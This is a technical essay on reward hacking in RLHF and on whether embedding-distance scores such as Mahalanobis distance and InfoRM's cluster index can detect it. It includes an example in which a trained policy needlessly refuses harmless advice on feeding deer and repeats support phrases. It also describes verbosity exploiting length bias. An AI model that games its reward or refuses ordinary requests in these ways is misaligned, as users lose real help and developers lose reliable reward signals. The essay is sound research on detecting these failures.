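# Novelty versus error: why outliers in embedding space need not be reward hacks

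## Reward models, reward hacking and distance scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model using people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to build a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to write the kinds of answers that those mistakes favour. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one proposed safeguard, developers measure how far the reward model's internal representation of an answer lies from those of familiar answers, and lower the reward of distant answers or report them as hacks. The distance can be computed with simple linear algebra, but it is much harder to establish whether a distant answer has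 also been scored wrongly.

### The three training stages

Training starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide the training that follows into three stages.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. The resulting SFT model's answers often serve later as the reference for what counts as familiar. Imitation has limits because good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities like tone or tact rarely have one correct version to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

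In reward modelling, annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose between them. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

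To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that people prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

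Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the language model, now called the policy. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. Training then maximizes the policy's average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the SFT model, where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

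### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score from the reward model without being what people want. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to set out food for wild deer. The SFT model gave usable advice about what deer eat, where to put the food and which local rules to check. After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, the policy refused on ethical grounds, brought up substance use and mental health, and then kept repeating a sentence about reaching out for help and support. Miao and colleagues train their reward models on comparisons about harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and when a request really is dangerous, a refusal with a kind word about support is often the better answer. The reward model plausibly came to score this wording highly whatever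 the question.

Such mistakes can begin in the comparisons themselves. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than the other answer, and the label records only which one was preferred. If longer answers are preferred often enough, length predicts preference, and the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that produces long explanations because its reward model associates verbosity with quality.

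Reward error is distinct from the behaviour of reward hacking. It is the reward model's score for an answer minus the score the answer deserves, which is the score that would make the Bradley-Terry formula match what people would choose on a careful reading. A positive error means the reward model overrates the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a "reward gap" the same way, as proxy reward minus true reward, while Liu and colleagues reverse the subtraction, which flips the sign. An overrated answer does no harm if no policy ever writes it, but reinforcement learning makes overrated answers more likely.

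A small calculation shows why. Suppose one prompt has 1,000 candidate answers whose true quality and reward errors vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The errors average out to zero, so by the usual test the reward model is unbiased. If we pick the answer with the highest score, it will beat the average by about 4.6 points, and on average half of that lead, 2.3 points, will be error. Picking the highest score selects for the sum of quality and error, so the top answer tends to be high in both, even though nothing in the procedure targets errors.

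Reinforcement learning does the same thing through probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that, under the best possible policy for the objective with a KL penalty, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the SFT model times e^(r/τ), where r is its score and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the SFT model writes two equally good answers equally often, and only one is overrated, by one point, the policy will write the overrated answer about 7 times as often as the other when τ is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when τ is 0.1. A strong KL penalty therefore reduces the effect of scoring errors, but it reduces the effect of real improvements by the same factor, because quality affects the formula only through the score.

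As training goes on, the policy also begins to write things that were rare or absent in the preference data. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee that the reward model will score these new answers accurately, because those comparisons come from the old mix of answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a standard reward model outputs a single number with no principled measure of its uncertainty. Without such a measure, developers cannot practise pessimism, which means lowering a reward in proportion to its uncertainty. Distance from familiar answers is one candidate for this measure.

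### Embeddings and distance scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by a small scoring layer, the reward head. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers called an embedding, often the internal state at the last word, and the head uses it to compute the reward. In the simplest design, the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. There are 4,096 entries in Meta's LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in its LLaMA 70B. Answers that the network processes in similar ways get similar embeddings, so it makes sense to treat an embedding as a point in space and measure its distance from others.

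A distance score measures how far an answer's embedding is from a reference set, a collection of embeddings treated as familiar. Miao and colleagues use answers from the SFT model, so a distant answer is unlike what the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses a sample of the reward model's training data, so a distant answer is unlike what the reward model learned from. The same answer can therefore be close to one reference set and far from the other.

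Ordinary straight-line distance is a poor measure here, because embeddings spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for the spread. With μ as the average of the reference embeddings and Σ as their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together, the distance of an embedding z is

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

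Suppose two-dimensional reference embeddings have mean (0, 0) and vary independently along the two axes, with variance 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4. The standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so reference embeddings often deviate by 2 units along the first axis but rarely do so along the second.

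If the reference set follows a Gaussian distribution, about 61% of reference points lie farther out than (2, 0) and about 0.03% lie farther out than (0, 2). A threshold that flags the most distant 1% would sit at a distance of about 3, so it would pass (2, 0) and flag (0, 2). These figures apply only in two dimensions. Under the same assumption, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so a typical answer in a 4,096-entry embedding has a distance of about 64. With fewer than 4,097 reference answers at that size, the estimated matrix Σ has no inverse, and the formula fails unless developers first compress the embedding or adjust the matrix.

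Papers define distance scores differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the version used with image classifiers. This version has a separate mean for each class of image, leaves out the square root and puts a minus sign in front, so a high value means the image is familiar. *Pessimism's Paradox* uses cosine distance from the average reference embedding, which depends on the angle between the two vectors but not their lengths. Another common choice is nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from an embedding to the closest (or k-th closest) member of the reference set.

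The choice of distance measure can affect the results considerably. Miao and colleagues compared three measures inside a reward model they designed, which compresses the embedding to discard information irrelevant to preference. Cosine distances were close to zero for all answers, and Euclidean distances for hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily. Only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacks. The comparison covers one language model and one set of prompts, in a purpose-built embedding space.

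### Novelty, error and the four cases

An answer is novel if its embedding lies far from the reference set, whatever the answer's quality. Reward error is the gap between the score an answer gets and the score it deserves. An answer can be novel or familiar, with or without a reward error, which gives four combinations. The invented answers below all explain how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt.

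| Embedding | Score | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Correct | A tidy numbered list: blot the stain, rinse in cold water, work in detergent, check before drying. It gets a high score and deserves it. |
| Near | Wrong | The same tidy list in the same friendly tone, except that it begins with a hot tumble dryer, which sets the stain. It gets the same high score. |
| Far | Correct | The right steps in rhyming couplets. The reward model has seen almost no verse, but it gives a high score and the answer deserves it. |
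| Far | Wrong | The words "Great question!" forty times over, with a higher score than the numbered list. |

The dryer answer and the "Great question!" answer can both lead to reward hacking, since a policy that drifts towards either earns reward for something no one wants. Of the two, only the "Great question!" answer would exceed a distance threshold, but the couplets would exceed it too. A reward model can also score an answer too low. If it had marked the couplets down for being odd, their score would be wrong without any reward hacking, and a distance penalty would make it even less accurate.

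The two-dimensional example shows how loosely distance and reward can be related. Suppose the reward head is a weighted sum that gives the first coordinate a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The point (2, 0) then gets a reward of 2 at a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and the point (0, 2) gets a reward of 0 at a distance of 4. The distance score flags the second point, whose deviation has no effect on the reward. The reward depends only on the first coordinate, where a deviation of that size is ordinary. Real reward heads weight thousands of entries, but the formula for D(z) does not contain those weights.

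Anyone who uses a distance score needs to know how well it separates right from wrong, as well as near from far. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) studied this question for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They distinguished inputs unlike the training data from inputs the model gets wrong, and asked how useful a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be. Because they knew which test images came from outside the training data, they could simulate such a detector, which they tested on 27 collections of unfamiliar images with two classifiers. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object absent from training, the detector in the typical experiment still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the images were distorted or deliberately manipulated. It also rejected many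 correct predictions. On images brightened enough to look clearly altered, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, and a perfect detector would reject all of the remaining correct answers.

*Pessimism's Paradox* offers tentative evidence that distance and error can also diverge in language models. It compares policies trained on preference pairs with a weaker or stronger pull towards their starting point. With a stronger pull, the policies' answers were closer to the average of the reward model's training data, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about them. Neither trend reversed across the settings tested. Disagreement is only a proxy for error, so this does not show that the nearer answers were scored less accurately.

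Most of Guérin and colleagues' images had not been tuned against the classifier. The exceptions were the manipulated images, a third of the collections, which algorithms had altered to make the classifier fail. Reinforcement learning also tunes a policy's answers against a model, because it selects answers that raise the reward model's score. Far answers that appear late in training may therefore include a larger share of overrated ones than a random set of unusual answers would. The same selection acts on near answers, which a distance score does not flag.

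## Interpreting a distance score: unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Miao and colleagues penalize distance partly because hacks tend to lie far out, but in an appendix they also derive the penalty from a statistical argument about how badly a reward model might have misjudged an answer. The argument explains why distance is connected to reward error, but it only limits the size of the error, and the limit applies equally to overrated and underrated answers. It also holds only under conditions that real preference data can easily violate.

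### From uncertain weights to distance

The simplest reward head scores an embedding z with a weighted sum of its entries, wᵀz, where w is the list of weights. Suppose some ideal weights, w*, would give every answer the correct score. Training on a limited number of comparisons produces an estimate, ŵ, which differs from w* by an unknown amount.

The comparisons determine some weights better than others. If the preferred and rejected answers often differ in the first entry of their embeddings, the annotators' choices carry a lot of information about the first weight. If the two answers hardly ever differ in the second entry, almost any second weight would fit the choices equally well. Statisticians describe the remaining doubt with a confidence set, the collection of weights that the data have not ruled out. In this derivation it contains every w for which

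(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ B

Here Σ records how much the embeddings of SFT answers vary in each direction, and B controls the size of the set. The set is narrow in directions where the answers vary a lot and wide where they vary little.

Now take one answer and look for the lowest score that any weights in the set would give it. Write Δ for w − ŵ, the error in the weights. The score is then ŵᵀz + Δᵀz, where the first term is the reward model's own score and the second is the effect of the error. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, limits the second term:

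|Δᵀz| = |(Σ^½ Δ)ᵀ (Σ^−½ z)| ≤ √(Δᵀ Σ Δ) × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) ≤ √B × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

The last square root is the Mahalanobis distance of z from the origin. Miao and colleagues then measure distance from the average SFT embedding μ instead. This makes sense because Bradley-Terry scores have meaning only in comparison, so we can count every score from that of the average SFT answer and replace z with z − μ throughout. The result is

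lowest plausible score = reward model's score − √B × D(z)

In training, they replace √B with a coefficient that they choose by trying several values.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the reference embeddings have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and the reward head has weights 1 and 0. If √B is 0.5, the first weight could be wrong by up to 0.25 and the second by up to 1. The point (2, 0), at distance 1, has a score of 2 and a margin of 0.5. The point (0, 2), at distance 4, has a score of 0 and a margin of 2. It makes sense for the distance score to flag the second point, even though its deviation has no effect on the reward, because the weight of 0 is only an estimate and the familiar answers vary too little along that axis to show whether it is right.

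### The margin extends in both directions

The inequality limits the size of Δᵀz, whether it is positive or negative. The confidence set is symmetric around ŵ, so if some weights in the set would lower an answer's score by two points, others would raise it by two points. The highest plausible score is therefore the reward model's score plus √B × D(z).

Suppose an answer has a score of 3 and a margin of 2. Its deserved score could be anywhere from 1 to 5, and the distance would be the same in every case. If it deserves 1, the reward model has overrated it by two points, and subtracting the margin corrects the mistake. If it deserves 3, the score was right, and subtracting the margin makes it two points too low. If it deserves 5, the reward model had already underrated it by two points, and subtracting the margin makes the score four points too low.

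Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, state their version of the bound with an absolute value, which makes the two-sidedness explicit. Writing e for the embedding, r* for the deserved reward and r̂ for the estimate, they show that with high probability

|r* − r̂| ≤ b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) + a constant

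where M sums up the embeddings in the preference data and b depends on those data and on the confidence level. They call the first term on the right the uncertainty of the reward. It is a ceiling on the error, and a high ceiling is compatible with no error at all. A large distance therefore means that the data leave room for a large mistake, which is weaker than evidence that the reward model has made one.

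With a linear reward, no error in the weights can make the reward model overrate both of two opposite points. Take (0, 2) and (0, −2), both at distance 4, and suppose the model's second weight is 0, so it scores both points 0. If that weight should have been 1, the correct scores are 2 and −2, so the model underrates the first point and overrates the second. If the weight should have been −1, the model overrates the first and underrates the second. A distance penalty lowers both scores by the same amount in either case.

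This is hard to see in the derivation because it chooses the worst weights separately for each answer. In effect, it assumes a second weight of −1 when it scores (0, 2) and +1 when it scores (0, −2). Miao and colleagues begin with the worst case for the policy's average reward, then treat it as equal to the average of the worst cases for single answers, which is generally lower. For a policy that writes the two answers equally often, the worst-case average reward is 0, because any error in the second weight cancels out, while the average of the separate worst cases is −2. Zhang and colleagues use one set of weights for the whole policy and prove that their method is less pessimistic than penalizing answers one at a time.

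An answer's distance doesn't show whether its score is too high or too low. Reinforcement learning tends to pick up overrated answers, which is some evidence that the score is too high, but that evidence comes from how the answer arose. A couplet that a user typed in for scoring could have the same embedding as one that a policy reached after thousands of training steps, even though only the policy's couplet has been through any selection.

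### When near answers have large errors

The derivation requires that some weighted sum of the embedding's entries gives every answer the score it deserves, so the embedding has to contain whatever makes an answer good or bad. If the network gives the invented laundry answer that begins with a hot tumble dryer almost the same embedding as the correct list, any set of weights gives the two answers almost the same score. The error is then large, but the margin is small because both answers are close to familiar ones.

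Zhang and colleagues allow for this kind of misfit with the constant at the end of their bound. They leave the constant out when they compare answers, arguing that it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only an upper limit on the misfit, which can be zero for the correct list and several points for the dryer list. Their proof also assumes an infinitely wide network, as does other theoretical work on language models. Miao and colleagues prove their result for a linear head, but the proof does not apply to the reward model they train, which passes its compressed embedding through a small nonlinear network.

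A second condition concerns which data define "familiar". The comparisons determine the weights, so the matrix in the confidence set should describe the preference data. Miao and colleagues start with such a matrix, built from the differences between preferred and rejected embeddings, but replace it with one built from SFT answers. To justify this, they assume that the answers in the preference data are independent draws from the SFT model, which they call reasonable because developers typically collect preferences on SFT answers. In their main experiments, however, they fine-tuned the SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and trained the reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons. Anthropic collected those comparisons before any of the four language models in the experiments existed, so the SFT models cannot have written the answers.

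Independence is doubtful even when the SFT model writes the answers, because the two answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. Two answers about laundry have a lot in common that an answer about deer does not. Suppose that differences between prompts account for 3.9 of the variance of 4 along the first axis, and differences between answers to the same prompt account for only 0.1. The average squared difference within a comparison would then be 0.2, which is 40 times smaller than the 8 implied by independence, so the margin along that axis should be about 6.3 times as wide. An answer that lies 2 units out along the axis because of its wording, not its topic, would still have a distance of 1, but its real margin would be about 3.2 instead of the apparent 0.5.

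Miao and colleagues build on theoretical work that avoids this problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the differences within each comparison, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Zhang and colleagues instead sum over the preferred and rejected embeddings separately, so variation between prompts also enters their matrix.

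### Biased labels and the amount of data

All these bounds also assume that annotators' choices depend only on the deserved scores and random variation. Zhu and colleagues define the true reward as the one that generates the labels. If annotators have a consistent bias, the weights that generate the labels include it, and the confidence set closes in on those weights instead of the ones that give the deserved scores.

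Suppose raters unconsciously add 0.01 points for every word, a simplified form of the length bias that researchers have found in real preference data. Take a concise answer that deserves a score of 3 and add 200 words of filler that don't change its quality. A reward model that has learned from these raters will give the padded answer a score of about 5. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the size of the confidence set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves the margin. If the margin for the padded answer is 2.5 after 10,000 comparisons, it will be 1.25 after 40,000.

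| Comparisons | Score | Margin | Plausible range | Contains the deserved score of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | Yes |
| 40,000 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 to 6.25 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 to 5.25 | No |

The extra labels make the reward model more certain of a wrong score, since each batch comes from raters with the same preference for length. The padded answer need not look unusual either. Raters can pass on this preference only if they compare answers of different lengths, so length has to vary in the preference data. The margin is narrow in directions where the data vary, so a consistent bias is easiest to learn where a distance score is least likely to flag an answer.

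Zhang and colleagues report that their uncertainty measure tracked the gap between true and estimated reward in an experiment where they knew the true reward. In such experiments, researchers normally generate the labels from the known reward, so the labels have no consistent bias. The result is good evidence about errors caused by too little data, but the experiment did not test biased labels.

The table also shows that the margin depends on how much data the reward model was trained on, which the usual distance score leaves out. Zhang and colleagues sum the embeddings in their matrix, so twice the data makes the matrix roughly twice as large and narrows the margin. Zhu and colleagues average over the comparisons and account for the amount of data in a separate factor, 1/√n. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance also uses an average, the normalized covariance matrix, but has no such factor. An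 answer at distance 4 therefore stays at about distance 4 whether the reward model was trained on 10,000 comparisons or a million. If its margin was 2 points with 10,000 comparisons, it would be 0.2 with a million. A developer who reuses a threshold or penalty coefficient from a small reward model project in a large one will penalize the same answers just as heavily, although the statistical reason for doing so has mostly gone.

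Taking the amount of data into account again has its own drawback, as an experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates. They tested whether uncertainty about a classifier's weights, called epistemic uncertainty, helps to recognize unfamiliar images. They took features from an image network, fitted a final layer that sorted pictures into airplanes, dogs and trucks, and kept a distribution of plausible weights for that layer instead of one estimate. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and the classifier got worse at recognizing unfamiliar images, until it did about as well as one with a single set of weights. With unlimited data, the uncertainty about the weights would vanish even though unfamiliar images would still exist.

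For a reward model, this means that one number cannot both keep flagging unusual answers and measure how far off the weights could be. A distance with a normalized covariance keeps flagging unusual answers however much data the model has seen, but it no longer measures the possible error in the weights. A margin that shrinks with the data does measure that error, if the other conditions hold, but it will eventually stop flagging anything.

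### Novelty and error as separate problems

The question of whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong is older than reward models. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper on novelty detection in neural networks is an early landmark, and researchers have since written extensively about detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Many of these researchers treat such a detector as a safety device because they assume a network is reliable near its training data and unreliable elsewhere.

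In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) separated the task of predicting whether a classifier had labelled an input correctly from the task of predicting whether the input came from a different source than the training data. For both tasks, they used the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label as the score. They then measured how often the score correctly ranked a random pair containing one input of each kind, so guessing would give 50%.

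The score often worked well, but success at detecting a model's errors did not predict success at detecting unfamiliar text. For a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the score reached 82% at detecting errors and 95% at telling film reviews from product reviews. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, it reached 96% at detecting errors, but only 80% at telling words in newspaper text from words in tweets and 61% at telling them from words in weblogs.

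Guérin and colleagues, whose simulated perfect novelty detector appeared in the previous section, tested most directly whether detecting unfamiliar inputs can stand in for detecting errors. They assembled 27 sets of unfamiliar images, nine for each of three standard image collections. In each group of nine, three sets showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained images altered by attack algorithms.

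The sets with new kinds of object are the most favourable to novelty detection. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a frog correctly, so every unfamiliar image is an error and the perfect detector never rejects a correct prediction. The typical miss rate of more than 7% reported earlier comes from these sets. Reward models are a less favourable case because they have no fixed list of labels for an answer to fall outside, and every answer, however odd its form, has a correct score that the model might give. The altered images are the closer comparison, because on them the perfect detector also rejected correct predictions.

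Brightness is the clearest example of the difficulty. Guérin and colleagues brightened one collection's test images in steps and recorded one network's accuracy at each level. The last column below is derived from that accuracy.

| Brightness level | Accuracy | Correct and wrong predictions lost if a detector rejects 100 such images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | None rejected |
| 2 | 0.804 | 80 correct, 20 wrong |
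| 3 | 0.552 | 55 correct, 45 wrong |
| 4 | 0.379 | 38 correct, 62 wrong |

No level marks an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. If we draw the line after level 1, a perfect detector rejects four correct predictions at level 2 for every error it prevents. If we draw it after level 3, the detector lets through a set of images on which the network is wrong almost half the time. The accuracy figures would help someone choose where to draw the line, but a detector of unfamiliarity does not use them. Guérin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that, with data as complex as images, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span. They conclude that only the training images are unambiguously familiar.

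Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, one of which used Mahalanobis distance. The ranking depended on the task. A detector called Outside-the-Box, which flags any input whose features lie outside the range of the training data, caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from the results for unfamiliar inputs. They therefore recommend that researchers judge every detector by the errors it catches, which takes little extra work when the correct labels are available.

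In a smaller experiment, Guérin and colleagues fitted Outside-the-Box to only the training images that the network had classified correctly. This excluded 127 of the 50,000 images, and the excluded images often lay apart from the others of their class. The average share of errors caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain is small, but a reference set of SFT answers also includes errors, and the problem may be worse there. Some of those answers already have scores that are too high, and including them gives similar answers low distance scores, so they count as familiar.

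*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) tested how well methods from several research traditions catch a classifier's failures, including methods that check whether an input resembles the training data. The probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label again performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the more advanced methods consistently beat this baseline across medical datasets, and that methods good at recognizing unfamiliar images were not necessarily good at detecting errors on familiar ones. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also found out-of-distribution methods poorly suited to detecting failures.

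The baseline that did so well has no safe counterpart in a reward model. The nearest equivalent would be the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the answer to a reference answer. Reinforcement learning raises that probability for every answer it favours, so a successful exploit would look like a confident and correct judgment.

### Whether distance detects novelty

Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect novelty detector, but Li and colleagues question whether the usual methods detect novelty at all. A distance score measures whether a network's features for an input are unusual, and a network trained to separate a few categories need not learn features that distinguish other things. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than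 a familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

A larger experiment used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. To see how well any method based on the networks' features could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A detector in practice would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even this classifier made mistakes on the harder sets, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Mahalanobis distance did worse, partly because it used many irrelevant directions. Limiting it to the most useful directions improved its ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance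 which kind of unfamiliar image to expect. Much larger networks only slowly reduced the problems of missing information and irrelevant directions.

Reward models probably have the same blind spots. They are trained to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, so if few annotators noticed errors about tumble dryers, training would not encourage features that represent those errors. The compression that Miao and colleagues apply to the embedding can remove distracting variation from the distance, but it can also remove a feature that matters to quality if annotators overlooked it.

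A distance score can also miss novel points because of the shape of the reference set. In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on two crescent-shaped groups of points and placed three clusters of outliers around them. Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all the training data, computed with a single covariance matrix, missed two of the three clusters. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal points, it rejected only 39% of the outliers.

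An answer can have a low Mahalanobis distance even when it is unlike any of the SFT answers. Suppose, in one dimension, that half the SFT answers are short factual replies with embeddings around −10, half are long essays with embeddings around +10, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. The whole set then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 101. An answer at 0 is ten standard deviations from both groups, yet its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible value, while a typical essay has a distance of about 1. Using a separate mean for each group would solve the problem here if developers knew the groups in advance.

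### The case for novelty detection

Novelty detection has a clear purpose when unfamiliar inputs are certain to cause errors, as when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown a frog. Some kinds of detector also have a firmer theoretical basis than distance scores. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) analyses methods that train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and shows that several apparently different formulations of the task are equivalent to training a classifier to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. When trained together with an ordinary classifier, such a classifier did about as well as an established method of the same kind. Li and colleagues, despite their criticism, acknowledge that larger models and broader pretraining generally improve results on the standard tests.

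Methods that learn from examples need examples that resemble the cases they will be used on. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with an extra category for "anything else" that they filled with cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra category, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. A detector trained on known reward hacks could have a similar problem. If its training examples included forty repetitions of "Great question!", it would probably recognize forty repetitions of "Happy to help!", but it would have no basis for flagging the dryer.

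## Checking the evidence that outliers are reward hacks

The most direct evidence for treating outliers as hacks comes from *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It introduced a reward model designed to make hacks easier to see, and found that hacked answers formed their own clusters in the model's embedding space. The same six researchers wrote the 2025 paper discussed in the previous sections, which repeats the finding on more language models and adds the Mahalanobis penalty. Their experiments give good reason to believe that certain hacks lie far from familiar answers. But developers who penalize outliers rely on the converse, that answers far from familiar ones are hacks, and the experiments support this much less well.

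### How the bottleneck works

An ordinary reward model's embedding records a lot that has no bearing on preference, such as the topic of the question. InfoRM adds a narrow stage between the language model and the reward, called an information bottleneck, and training pushes this stage to keep only what helps to predict the annotators' choices. The training goal uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the text, S its compressed embedding and Y the annotators' choice, training maximizes

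I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

The first term favors embeddings that predict the choice. The second penalizes any other information they retain about the text, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real text, so Miao and colleagues maximize a lower bound that is easy to compute. For each answer, the language model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of the compressed embedding, which has 128 or 256 entries. The entry's value is a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, and a small network turns the drawn values into a reward. Training raises the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotators' choices and, at price β, lowers the KL divergence between each bell curve and a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an entry with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

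½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, but it carries no information about the answer. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 carries a clear signal and adds a penalty of about 2.3, or 0.23 after multiplying by a β of 0.1. Training favours such an entry only if the signal improves the predictions by more than the penalty. Because the penalty grows with the square of the mean, training also keeps the embeddings of the preference data close to the centre. Training does not control where a very different answer lands, so it may land far away. Miao and colleagues cite research in other fields in which similar bottlenecks helped to detect anomalies.

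### The case for treating outliers as hacks

In 2025, Miao and colleagues tested four language models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They had the SFT models and the policies answer prompts from 15 datasets, which included general instructions, questions with false premises, questions that invite common misconceptions, and harmful requests. They used GPT-4 to mark the hacked answers among the policies' answers, and plotted how far each answer lay from the SFT answers in InfoRM's compressed embedding space. They report that in all 60 combinations of language model and dataset, the hacked answers lay far from the SFT answers, while the policy's other answers overlapped with them.

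This result is unlikely to be a coincidence. GPT-4 saw only the prompts and answers, not the distances. Thirteen of the 15 datasets were not used to train the reward models, and the language models came from three different developers. In 2024, Miao and colleagues had already found the pattern on another model, Vicuna 7B, with 16 datasets. The pattern persisted at every bottleneck size and value of β they tried.

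The timing of the outliers also supports the view that they are reward hacks. When the researchers trained a policy against an ordinary reward model in 2024, outliers appeared suddenly between steps 600 and 700 of reinforcement learning and persisted. In the 2025 experiments, outliers were rare early in training and became much more common later. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's answers also did worse against the SFT model's in GPT-4's ratings late in training.

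Miao and colleagues then used the outliers to decide when to stop training. On Llama 2 7B, stopping when outliers multiplied produced a much better policy than training to the end, and a better one than training with a KL penalty. A rise in outliers therefore seems to be a useful warning that a policy is deteriorating. It may not be better than simpler warnings, though, because any rule that stops a deteriorating policy early enough will help.

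The pattern also has a plausible explanation that fits the statistical bound in the previous section. A reward model is likely to make its largest mistakes where it has the least training data, so a policy optimized for high scores should end up there.

### The Cluster Separation Index

To track hacking during training, developers need a number as well as a plot. The 2024 version, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), takes three steps. The calculation first groups the policy's answers into clusters in the compressed embedding space, using an algorithm called DBSCAN that finds dense groups without needing to know how many there are. It then measures the straight-line distance from the centre of each cluster to the nearest SFT answer. Finally, it multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds up the results:

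CSI = Σ (size of cluster) × (distance from its centre to the nearest SFT answer)

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers. One cluster of 900 has its centre 0.1 units from the nearest SFT answer, and another of 100 has its centre 5 units away. The index is 900 × 0.1 + 100 × 5 = 590. With 2,000 answers in the same proportions, it would double to 1,180, so two values are comparable only if they come from the same number of answers.

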